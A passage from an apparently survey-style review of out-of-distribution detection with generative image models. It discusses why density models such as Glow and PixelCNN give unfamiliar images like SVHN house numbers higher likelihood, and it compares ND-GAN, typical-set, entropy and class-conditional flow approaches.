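The generators' higher accuracy on digits doesn't settle this. In the combined system, the CNN supplies all the labels, and the generators only decide whether to answer. A natural test would use the distance to the nearest training image to decide instead, with the same CNN and the same mixture. The generators might still do better, because they can fill gaps between training images and so recognise unusual digits as familiar. But they might do worse, because the images they fill those gaps with may include characters that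 aren't digits.

The closest available evidence comes from *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018), which compared many detectors on seven image collections and two kinds of noise. Each experiment chose the detector's threshold with the help of one unfamiliar collection and tested it on another. The paper used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, so guessing would be right half the time.

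On small images such as MNIST digits, distances to the nearest training images in pixel space worked at least as well as the other methods. Averaged over all collections, even a single nearest neighbour was more accurate than softmax confidence or an ensemble of five networks. Detection got worse when Shafaei and colleagues measured distances between the compressed codes of autoencoders and VAEs instead of between pixels. On larger and more varied photographs, nearest neighbours in pixel space did little better than guessing.

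Reconstruction error from an autoencoder was also nearly perfect on MNIST. MNIST may be too easy a test to show the value of a generative model, because several simple methods already solve it. Shafaei and colleagues didn't test Omniglot, and they left out GAN-based detectors because they couldn't tell which design choices would make the comparison fair. Their results make it plausible that nearest neighbours would have matched the generators on the mixture, but we can't confirm this without running that experiment.

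In the one-digit tests by Perera and colleagues, one generative model, the VAE, did better than a simple similarity method, but another, AnoGAN, did worse. The VAE had a mean AUROC of 0.970 and AnoGAN had 0.913, compared with 0.951 for the one-class support vector machine, which measures similarity to training images and generates nothing.

### A generator that is supposed to make mistakes

At about the same time, Mark Kliger and Shachar Fleishman proposed a different way to combine classification and novelty detection with a GAN. Their method, ND-GAN (2018), trains a single GAN for all ten digits. Its discriminator is a classifier with eleven outputs, one for each digit and one for "fake". At test time the system runs only the discriminator, once per image, and treats the image as novel if the "fake" output is high enough.

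If a digit generator produces an image of a letter, that is a defect in the method of Wang and colleagues, but it is useful in ND-GAN because it gives the discriminator an example of something to reject. Kliger and Fleishman cite an earlier experiment in which a GAN trained on MNIST digits generated Latin letters.

The reasoning starts from a standard result about GANs. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image *x* the probability *D*(*x*) of being real, where

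$$\frac{1-D(x)}{D(x)}=\frac{p_g(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}$$

and *p*_g is the density of generated images. Suppose the generator produces novel images a share π of the time and ordinary digits otherwise. Then *p*_g = π *p*_novel + (1 − π) *p*_data, and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{1-D(x)}{D(x)}=\pi\,\frac{p_{\text{novel}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}+(1-\pi)$$

The right-hand side rises with the ratio of the novel density to the familiar density, and that ratio is the best possible score for telling novel images from familiar ones. With π = 0.5, *D* is 0.66 for an image that is a hundred times more common among digits than among novel images, and 0.02 for one that is a hundred times more common among novel images than among digits.

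The result holds only if the generator's unusual images follow the same distribution as the novel images the system will encounter. Kliger and Fleishman point out that nobody can design such a generator without knowing something about the novel images, so they settle for one whose mistakes lie close to the training data. They train it with feature matching, in which the generator learns to reproduce the average features that the discriminator computes from real images, rather than to fool the discriminator. Earlier experiments with simple artificial data had shown that a generator trained this way produces both realistic samples and near misses.

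They trained ND-GAN on MNIST with only 100 labelled examples of each digit and tested it on novel images from Omniglot and notMNIST. As a control, they also ran a test in which all the images came from one collection, ICDAR 2003, with digits as familiar and letters as novel, so a detector couldn't pass merely by telling two collections apart. They excluded letters that are easy to mistake for digits, such as O, l and S. In all three tests, ND-GAN had a higher AUROC than the other methods, which were softmax confidence, the entropy of the class probabilities, and distances to nearest neighbours in the classifier's feature space.

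The detector's advantage was much smaller when the novel images were also digits. In ten further experiments, Kliger and Fleishman left one digit out of the training data each time and tested whether the detector flagged it as novel.

| Score | Mean AUROC over ten held-out digits |
|---|---|
| ND-GAN | 0.971 |
| Entropy of class probabilities | 0.964 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.963 |
| Distance to five nearest neighbours | 0.924 |
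| Distance to one nearest neighbour | 0.846 |

ND-GAN did best on seven of the ten held-out digits, but softmax confidence and entropy did better when 1, 4 or 6 was held out. The nearest-neighbour results don't fill the gap in Wang and colleagues' evidence, because they use distances between a trained classifier's feature vectors, not between images. A classifier trained without 4s doesn't need features that distinguish a 4 from a 9, and the single nearest neighbour had its lowest AUROC, 0.680, when 4 was held out.

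## Do density models give unfamiliar images low likelihood?

A density threshold can reject unfamiliar images only if the model gives them lower likelihood than familiar ones. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues tested deep generative models of images and found that the models often gave unfamiliar images higher likelihood.

### Higher likelihood for the wrong images

They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on one image dataset, then measured the likelihood it assigned to new images from that dataset and from another one. The table gives bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood.

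| Training set | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so the difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers. This corresponds to a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher. Under the clothing model, the difference in favour of digits is 882 bits per image.

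Nearly the whole range of likelihoods shifted, so a few odd images don't explain these averages. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) used the likelihood from a model trained on CIFAR-10 to detect SVHN images and measured an AUROC of 0.083, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in a PixelCNN and a VAE. Glow also gave house numbers higher likelihood than its training data when they trained it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, or on ImageNet. The ImageNet model also gave CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 higher likelihood, but only modestly. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping training early wouldn't have helped either, because the house numbers had higher likelihood throughout training.

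The failure disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihood than house numbers, and one trained on MNIST gives images of clothing lower likelihood than digits. Any explanation of the failure has to account for why it occurs in only one direction.

### Which unfamiliar images get high likelihood?

Nalisnick and colleagues first looked for a cause inside Glow. A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of the log density of the transformed image and a log determinant that corrects for stretching. House numbers scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 photographs on the first term but much higher on the second, so the determinant seemed to explain their higher likelihood. To check, they trained a version of Glow whose determinant is the same for every image, and house numbers still got higher likelihood than the photographs.

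This constant-volume version is simple enough to analyse. Nalisnick and colleagues approximate the log-likelihood by a quadratic function around an average image *x*₀ and assume that both collections have this average. The mean log-likelihood of the unfamiliar images *q* then exceeds that of the training images *p* by about

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2\log p_\theta(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_p)\right\}$$

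where *p*_θ is the model's density, ∇² is the matrix of its second derivatives (the curvature), and Σ is the covariance of each collection.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian, fitted to data with mean 0 and variance 1. Its log density is −*x*²/2 plus a constant, so the average log density of the training data is −0.5 plus that constant. Unfamiliar data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 have a higher average, −0.125 plus the constant, because they lie closer to the peak.

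In the constant-volume Glow, the variances of each colour channel, summed over all pixel positions, are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. The formula becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian that the flow maps images to, and the α's depend on the network's weights. Squares can't be negative, so the approximation favours house numbers whatever weights training produces. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. This accounts for the asymmetry, and it makes a prediction that they confirmed: moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, raised the likelihood of both collections.

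The derivation covers only constant-volume flows and image collections with similar average pixel values, and Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude. It doesn't apply to Omniglot characters or MNIST digits under a model trained on CIFAR-10, because those images are mostly black, so their average is very different. Serrà and colleagues found that such images get even higher likelihood than images of house numbers. The table shows how well low likelihood under their Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 identified each collection as unfamiliar.

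| Unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Omniglot characters | 0.001 |
| MNIST digits | 0.001 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 0.010 |
| Images of one constant colour | 0.024 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.582 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 |
| CelebA faces | 0.621 |
| Random noise | 1.000 |

Serrà and colleagues propose that likelihood mostly reflects how simple an image is. They measured simplicity by the image's file size after lossless compression, such as PNG. Across all collections, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was stronger than −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and stronger than −0.75 for models trained on FashionMNIST. Replacing the likelihood with the compressed size would give almost the same detection results, even though a file compressor contains no information about animals or vehicles.

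Serrà and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which they divided noise images into blocks and replaced each block with its average colour, increasing the block size until the whole image had one colour. Likelihood rose at each step. They attribute this to falling complexity, but averaging also reduces variance. The average of four independent values has a quarter of the variance of one value. The test therefore also fits the variance explanation, so the results for Omniglot and MNIST are better evidence that simplicity itself matters.

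Simple images may receive high likelihood because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in photographs of almost anything. A model can use this regularity to predict most of a smooth image, whatever the image shows. Li and colleagues likewise attribute the failure of flows to a design that favours correlations between nearby pixels over the objects in the picture.

If this explanation is right, a different architecture could change the result, and there is some evidence that it does. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) cites an experiment in which Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, with fully connected ones. The new model had worse likelihoods overall but detected unfamiliar images better on the problematic pairs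 of image collections.

### High density but almost no samples

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers, even though the model assigns house numbers high density. Similarly, they never saw the FashionMNIST model generate an all-black image, even though it had the highest density of any image they gave the model.

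They explain this with the typical set, the region where nearly all samples from a distribution fall. For a single image, the typical set contains every *x* whose negative log density is within a small margin ε of its average value, the entropy *H*:

$$\left|-\log p(x)-H\right|\le\varepsilon$$

An image can fall outside this set because its density is unusually high as well as because it is unusually low.

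The standard example is a Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and a variance of 1 in each. Its density peaks at the centre, but samples typically lie about √3,072, or 55, from the centre, and more than 99.9% lie between 53 and 58 from it. The density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than at that typical distance.

Samples almost never fall in the high-density region because it has so little volume. Take two thin shells of equal thickness, one at the usual distance from the center and one at half that distance. The density in the inner shell is about 10⁵⁰⁰ times higher, but its volume is about 10⁹²⁴ times smaller. A sample is therefore about 10⁴²⁴ times less likely to fall in the inner shell.

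Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, start from the same observation that a model's typical set and its high-density region may not coincide. If house numbers occupy a region like the centre of the Gaussian, the density rule fails because it flags only low-density images as novel.

Even in two dimensions, a region can have high density but low probability. Suppose a model spreads 99.99% of its probability evenly over a 1-by-1 square and the remaining 0.01% evenly over a separate strip that is 1 long and one millionth wide. The density is about 1 in the square and 100 in the strip, yet only one sample in 10,000 comes from the strip. Making the strip thinner while keeping its probability at 0.01% raises its density without changing how often the model samples from it. In the limit, the strip becomes a line, which has one dimension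 fewer than the square.

This matters for images because real images may lie in a region with far fewer dimensions than they have pixel values. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, suggest that such data may not have an ordinary density over all pixel values. They note that a flow trained on FashionMNIST and restricted to a lower-dimensional surface correctly gave MNIST digits lower likelihood. They offer this as a direction for research, since one pair of datasets doesn't show that the restriction works in general.

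The typical set can't explain every failure. Nalisnick and colleagues themselves report that the likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped almost perfectly for a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST and tested on notMNIST letters, and for a Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images had neither unusually high nor unusually low likelihood, so no rule based on likelihood alone could detect them.

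Typicality also depends on the property measured. Li and colleagues compare two properties of a sample from a high-dimensional Gaussian, its distance from the centre and the average of its coordinates. In 3,072 dimensions, the point whose coordinates all equal 1 lies 55.4 from the centre, a typical distance. But the average coordinate of a sample is almost always within 0.06 of zero, so an average of 1 is extremely unusual. The centre has a typical average, but its distance of zero is extremely unusual.

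Zhang and colleagues make a related objection using a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable single sequence is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75 heads. Replacing one sequence of exactly 75 heads in that set with the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size and makes it slightly more probable, because all heads is about 850 billion times more probable than the sequence it replaced. Being small and containing nearly all samples is therefore not enough to justify using the typical set. Its distinguishing property is that its members have nearly equal probability, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why novelty detection should require that.

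### Would a perfect model fail too?

The typical-set explanation implies that a density threshold could fail even with a perfect model of the training distribution. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem reach the same conclusion by another route. They split the average log-likelihood of a collection *Q* under a model *P*_θ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-H(Q)$$

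The first part measures how badly the model fits *Q*. The second is the entropy of *Q*, the average number of bits an ideal model of *Q* would need per image (with base-2 logarithms). A varied collection has high entropy, so even its ideal model gives it low likelihood. Unfamiliar images can therefore get higher likelihoods than familiar ones despite a worse fit, if their entropy is sufficiently lower.

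The figures from Nalisnick and colleagues put a lower bound on the CIFAR-10 model's misfit to SVHN. They also trained a Glow on SVHN, which needed 2.057 bits per dimension for new house numbers. No model can average fewer bits than the entropy, so the entropy of SVHN is at most about 2.057. The CIFAR-10 model needed 2.389 bits for the same images, so at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image, comes from the misfit. The CIFAR-10 model is a very poor model of house numbers, but comparing its likelihoods on the two datasets doesn't reveal this, because CIFAR-10 photographs need even more bits.

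Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also show when a higher average likelihood for unfamiliar images implies a higher likelihood for most of them. Suppose the log-likelihood gap between a random unfamiliar image and a random familiar one has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then the unfamiliar image has the higher likelihood in at least 1 − σ²/μ² of pairs, which is at least 96% when μ is five times σ. They did not measure how much of the actual gap comes from entropy, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

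Zhang and colleagues argue that the models are at fault. They think it reasonable to assume that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number. A perfect model would then give house numbers a density of zero, or a log-likelihood of minus infinity, and the threshold would work perfectly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that this follows if the two collections can't overlap. Since real models don't give house numbers zero density, poor fit may be part of the problem.

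A very small error is enough to reverse the ranking. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the familiar distribution consists of a million equally probable images. Suppose there are also 10,000 unfamiliar images, and a model moves 1% of the probability from the familiar images to the unfamiliar ones, dividing it equally among them. The probability of each familiar image falls from 0.000001 to 0.00000099, while each unfamiliar image gets 0.000001. Every unfamiliar image is now more probable than every familiar one, yet the average log-likelihood of familiar images has fallen only from −13.82 to −13.83, and on average 99% of the model's samples are still familiar images. If there are only 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to reverse the ranking.

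Such a small estimation error can cause the reversal because the unfamiliar set is small. Zhang and colleagues think real collections may also differ in size, because there are far more ways to fill an image with texture than to fill it smoothly. House numbers and digits are smoother than photographs of animals or pictures of clothing. Estimation error could therefore produce the bias towards simple images that Serrà and colleagues measured.

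Training also does little to prevent such errors. Maximum likelihood heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a training image, but it penalises giving probability to the wrong images only indirectly, because less is left for the training images. Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, with an extra term that lowered the likelihood of particular unfamiliar images, and the likelihood of familiar images stayed high. So the same kind of model can fit the training set well without giving those unfamiliar images high likelihood, but ordinary training doesn't find that solution, and the researchers had to supply the unfamiliar images.

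One part of their case against the typical-set explanation is less convincing. They prove that no detector can perfectly separate familiar and unfamiliar distributions that overlap at all, and they consider this implausible for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. But the unavoidable error can be negligible. Suppose that all novel points lie within a distance of 1 from the centre of the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian. The distributions overlap, but a detector that rejects everything within that distance would almost never reject a sample from the Gaussian.

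The assumption that the collections don't overlap also can't be tested, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical of it. Adding any Gaussian noise to either collection would give every possible image some probability, however small, so the collections would overlap.

The explanations are easier to compare by what they imply about a perfect model.

| Explanation | Would a perfect model still fail? | Prediction |
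|---|---|---|
| Small variance | Not settled | Greyer images have higher likelihood |
| Simplicity and low-level features | Not settled | Likelihood follows compressed size, and changing the architecture changes the failure |
| Typical set | Yes | The model almost never generates the unfamiliar images |
| Entropy | Yes, if the collections overlap | The unfamiliar collection has much lower entropy |
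| Estimation error | No, if the collections don't overlap | Another model can fit familiar images about as well and avoid the failure |

Most of these predictions are compatible. House numbers have low variance, compress well and probably have low entropy, and a CIFAR-10 model doesn't generate them. The main conflict is over their true density under the CIFAR-10 distribution, which nobody can observe. The PixelCNN++ experiment supports estimation error as the explanation, because it shows that the training images alone don't make a model give unfamiliar images high likelihood. Simplicity is still the most useful guide to which unfamiliar collections will get high likelihood, since it applies to images that the variance formula doesn't cover.

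### Density depends on how the images are encoded

Le Lan and Dinh proved that a change of coordinates can reverse which inputs have higher density, even when the model has no errors. They argue that whether something is an anomaly shouldn't depend on the choice of coordinates, just as a photograph of a cat still shows a cat in another file format.

Changing coordinates can change which images have high density, even if the overall distribution is fixed in advance. For any two points, there is provably a change of coordinates that swaps their densities and leaves the distribution unchanged. A flow maps images to a Gaussian, but many different maps produce the same Gaussian, so knowing that the transformed images follow it doesn't determine which of them end up near the peak. The result also applies to the typical set, because its definition uses density.

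In an example that is easier to picture, they generated 15,625 coloured pixels, nearly all shades of black. About one in a thousand was white, and about one in ten thousand was a particular dark grey. A viewer sees a black image with a few white dots and would call the dots anomalies. But the black pixels are spread over a range of colour values a thousand times larger than the white pixels' range, so the two groups have the same density of about 0.001. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001, so a density threshold would flag only the dark grey pixels. These are the rarest, so the density rule isn't absurd here, but it misses the white pixels that a person would notice.

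Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of coordinates can't raise a density of zero. If unfamiliar images lie completely outside the familiar distribution, a perfect model gives them the lowest density in any coordinates. The objection therefore matters most where the two distributions overlap. The typical-set and estimation-error explanations also disagree about this overlap.

The choice of coordinates can't fully explain the house-number result. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues trained assigns a probability to each possible pixel value. Unlike densities, these probabilities don't change when one relabels the values, yet the PixelCNN failed in the same way as Glow. Le Lan and Dinh agree that relabelling leaves these probabilities unchanged, but they point out that someone still has to choose how to divide colours into separate values.

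### A better model can be a worse detector

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Deciding whether an input is novel requires the probability that it is OOD given its appearance. As in Smyth's formula for the "unknown" class, this depends on how *p*(*x* | OOD) compares with *p*(*x* | ID), and a density model of the training images supplies only *p*(*x* | ID). The ratio of the two densities also avoids the coordinate problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that such a ratio is a principled method in its own right, not merely a fix for density models.

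Li and colleagues illustrate the objection with a one-dimensional example. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0, and novel inputs follow one with mean 2. The model is also a Gaussian, and training can adjust only its mean, μ. All three distributions have variance 1. The table shows how well the model fits the familiar data and detects the novel data at four values of μ.

| Model mean μ | Average log density of familiar inputs | AUROC |
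|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3.42 | 0.92 |
| 0 | −1.42 | 0.86 |
| 1 | −1.92 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −3.42 | 0.14 |

The model fits best with μ = 0, the true mean, but detects novel inputs better with μ = −2. With μ = 0, it gives low density to very negative inputs, which are nearly always familiar. With μ = −2, density falls from left to right over almost all of the data, so the detector mainly rejects large positive inputs, which are the most likely to be novel. Li and colleagues note that detection is best as μ goes to minus infinity, where the fit is infinitely bad, though most of the improvement comes early in that decrease.

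The model with μ = −2 is the best detector in the table and the one with μ = 2 is far worse than guessing, even though they fit the familiar data equally badly. The μ = −2 model does well only because the novel inputs lie to the right. If half of them lay around −2 instead, its AUROC would fall to about 0.53, while the correct model's would stay at 0.86. So the example doesn't justify fitting a model badly when we don't know where novel inputs will appear.

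Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Without restrictions on what novel inputs may look like, every score does no better than guessing against some distributions. For density, they take a round two-dimensional Gaussian and change the sign of the second coordinate of every point in the upper left or lower right quarter. This moves all the points into the other two quarters, so the distribution is clearly different. But each point stays at the same distance from the centre and has the same density under the original model, so density can't be used to distinguish the two distributions.

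Zhang and colleagues also found a case in which a worse image model was better at detecting unfamiliar images. They treated a Glow model pretrained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, so they knew the exact density of every image, and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted new samples less well than the first (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but separated them better from CelebA faces (an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96). They count this among the odd consequences of assuming that familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. Li and colleagues see the same mismatch between fit and detection as a reason to doubt density models in general.

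Li and colleagues looked for this tension in larger models. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, to the features that a ResNet-50 computes from ImageNet photographs. They then made the model steadily worse by replacing its estimated covariance, in steps, with one that has equal variance in every direction. The likelihood of familiar photographs fell, but detection of the unfamiliar classes in ImageNet-OOD improved at every step.

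They also trained flows of an earlier design, RealNVP, in different sizes on CelebA and tested them on CIFAR-10. The models that gave familiar faces the lowest likelihood were poor detectors. As that likelihood rose, detection improved at first and then got worse. Likelihood on familiar images is therefore of some use in choosing a detector, but the best-fitting model isn't reliably the best choice.

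A perfect density can also reflect distinctions that the user doesn't care about. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, and a model captures the frequency of each breed, any particular dog will look about 100 times more novel than any particular cat. This doesn't help someone who wants to detect other animals. A model of just the two categories would suit this user better, but choosing the right categories requires some idea of what counts as novel.

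Newer image generators have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Its developers had trained it on ImageNet. Li and colleagues scored each image by the diffusion loss, which approximates the kind of lower bound on likelihood that VAEs use. This score detected the plants and animals of iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on Textures, a collection of close-ups of surfaces and patterns. When they added noise to texture images and had the model remove it, the model often restored the images accurately, although it had never trained on that collection.

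## Do class-by-class generative models work beyond handwritten digits?

Density models trained without labels often give unfamiliar images high likelihood. A class-conditional model, which estimates p(x|y) for each class, might do better because it can only classify well if an image's likelihood under one class falls as the image becomes more like another class. A threshold on that likelihood might therefore reject images that fit no class. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues tested this idea on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) and found that it worked much better on the digits.

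### Accuracy at the expense of likelihood

Fetaya and colleagues used a version of the flow model Glow that maps each class to its own Gaussian instead of mapping all images to one. Bayes' rule then gives the class probabilities. They compared this basic model with two variants. The reweighted variant adds a classification loss to the training objective. The split variant also uses a few of the transformed image's numbers for the label and the rest for everything else.

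| Model | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Reweighted | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Split | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

The split variant gained 27 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its likelihood was worse by 0.06 bits per dimension, or about 180 bits per image. Models other than flows have the same problem. A class-conditional PixelCNN++ classified only 25.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly after ordinary training. A heavily weighted classification loss raised this to 85.8% but worsened the likelihood from 3.05 to 3.34 bits per dimension.

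Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, found the same trade-off on ImageNet. The flow trained with the most weight on likelihood reached 67.3% accuracy at 4.34 bits per dimension. The flow trained with the most weight on labels reached 76.3% accuracy, close to an ordinary ResNet-50's 77.4%, but at 47.0 bits per dimension.

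Detection also suffered. Mackowiak and colleagues used a two-sided likelihood test to detect photographs with added noise, blur, fog or other damage. The AUROC was 0.74 for a flow with 71.7% accuracy, but 0.44 for the most accurate flow, which is worse than guessing. The photographs still showed ImageNet classes, so this test is weak evidence about detecting new classes. But it shows that a generative classifier can become nearly as accurate as an ordinary one and lose the ability to recognise unusual inputs.

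### How much is a label worth?

Fetaya and colleagues trace the poor accuracy to the training objective. The loss for an image and its label has two parts:

$$-\log p(x,y)=-\log p(x)-\log p(y\mid x)$$

The second part of the loss is log *C* for a model that ignores the label and gives each of *C* classes the same probability, or 3.3 bits with ten classes. The first part is about 10,660 bits for a CIFAR-10 photograph at 3.47 bits per dimension. Reducing the first part by 0.03% lowers the loss as much as going from random guessing to perfect classification, so maximum likelihood training does very little to make the model learn the classes.

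The same imbalance makes a wrong label hard to detect. Suppose we want the correct class to have a probability of at least 1 − δ. It is enough for its log-likelihood to exceed that of every other class by

$$\log C+\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

For ten classes and δ = 0.00001, the required gap is 13.8 nats (units of the natural logarithm), or about 20 bits. (The paper gives about 6, which is the result with base-10 logarithms.) A classifier can therefore assign 99.999% probability to a photograph showing a cat when its log-likelihood as a dog is only about 20 bits lower.

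Differences between ordinary photographs are far larger. Fetaya and colleagues set their CIFAR-10 threshold at 4 bits per dimension, and 21.4% of real test photographs exceeded it. Those photographs have log-likelihoods at least 1,400 bits below the average, so a further drop of 20 bits for a wrong label would not stand out from the normal variation. Fetaya and colleagues confirmed that no threshold could separate the likelihoods of test images under the correct class from those under the most likely wrong class.

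If a cat model accepts photographs of dogs, it would probably also accept a fox, even when foxes are not among the classes the system was taught. This is because the evidence about the animal may amount to tens of bits, while the background and texture account for thousands.

### Blends of two images

A blend of two photographs from different classes belongs to neither class, so a good model should give it low likelihood. Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images in proportions ranging from entirely one image to entirely the other. They used only images that the model classified correctly and accepted as real.

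For 1,487 pairs of digits, blends of the two images were less likely than the originals, and the model was less confident in either class. Every blend passed the threshold in only 0.5% of pairs. For 1,179 pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs, the blends were slightly more likely on average than the originals, and all of them passed, compared with only 78.6% of real test photographs at the same threshold.

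Fetaya and colleagues conclude that the CIFAR-10 model "mashes" the classes together, with no low-likelihood region between them. Nalisnick and colleagues' small-variance explanation also fits, because an equal blend of two unrelated photographs has about half the variance of either. The success on digits may be less impressive than it looks, because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, while a blend contains many grey ones. A model could therefore reject a blend without having learned the shapes of digits.

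The blends also help explain how the two models respond to attack. One attack starts with a real image of the wrong class and moves it towards the image it is meant to imitate, while keeping its likelihood above the threshold. This attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 and never on MNIST.

### Digits on photographic backgrounds

CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST both to classify and to model. To separate the two difficulties, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black background of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, leaving the digits unchanged. They also made versions with blurred backgrounds, which are easier to model.

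| Images | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on strongly blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on sharp photographs | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With sharp backgrounds, the reweighted model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but its likelihoods for blends behaved as they had on CIFAR-10, so poor classification can't be the cause of the failure. Fetaya and colleagues attribute it to the variation that remains within a class. Once you know that an MNIST image shows a 1, you can predict most of its pixels, but photographs of cats still vary in the cat's position, pose and background.

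This limits what the digit experiments can establish. Wang and colleagues' generator-per-class method rejected Omniglot characters, but these were drawn on the same plain background as the digits, so the character was almost the only thing to model.

### A close fit is not a guarantee

A better model would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but Fetaya and colleagues prove that even a nearly perfect fit doesn't guarantee that a model detects worst-case inputs. In their counterexample, nearly all inputs of class A lie in a thin shell around a ball, and a few lie inside the ball. The model spreads class A's probability evenly over the shell and the ball together. With 3,072 dimensions and a shell a tenth as thick as the ball's radius, the ball takes up about one part in 10¹²⁷ of the total volume. The model therefore gives class A almost no probability inside the ball and assigns that region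 to class B.

This mistake barely affects the fit, because few inputs lie inside the ball. But an attacker can push an ordinary class A input a short distance inwards. The model then confidently labels it B and assigns it a higher density than before, so a density threshold can't catch it. The attack works on more than a third of all inputs.

The proof shows that such a model can exist, but not that trained models resemble it. It also concerns small changes chosen by an attacker, so it can't be used to estimate how many ordinary images of new classes a model would accept.

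### Evidence in favour of generative classifiers

The strongest positive result on MNIST comes from Schott and colleagues, who built a classifier from one VAE per digit. It classified 99.0% of test digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary CNN. For each digit class, the classifier tries 8,000 random hidden vectors, improves the best one in 50 optimisation steps, and scores the class by the resulting bound on the likelihood.

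Schott and colleagues also changed how likelihoods become confidence. So that confidence falls when an input is unlikely under every class, they add a constant η to each class's term in Bayes' rule before dividing:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\alpha\ell_y(x)}+\eta}{\sum_c\left(e^{\alpha\ell_c(x)}+\eta\right)}$$

Here ℓ is the bound for each class and α is a fitted scale. Suppose the exponential is 1 for the best class and 0.001 for each of the other nine. The confidence is 99% without η and 91% with η = 0.01. If all ten exponentials are a billion times smaller, the confidence without η is still 99%, but with η it drops to about 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes.

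To test this, Schott and colleagues adjusted random noise to push the classifiers' confidence above 90%. The CNN gave high confidence to unrecognisable images, but the VAE classifier didn't. Adding the same constant to ordinary CNNs didn't help, so the likelihoods matter as well as the formula. The test used optimised noise, not characters from other alphabets. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, the VAE design classified only 54% of photographs correctly.

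Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, compared generative and discriminative models more directly. They trained three networks with nearly equal accuracy. The first was a standard classifier. The second encoded each image as a distribution over hidden vectors and classified those vectors. The third added a decoder that learned to reconstruct the image, which made it generative. In each network, all the classes shared one model.

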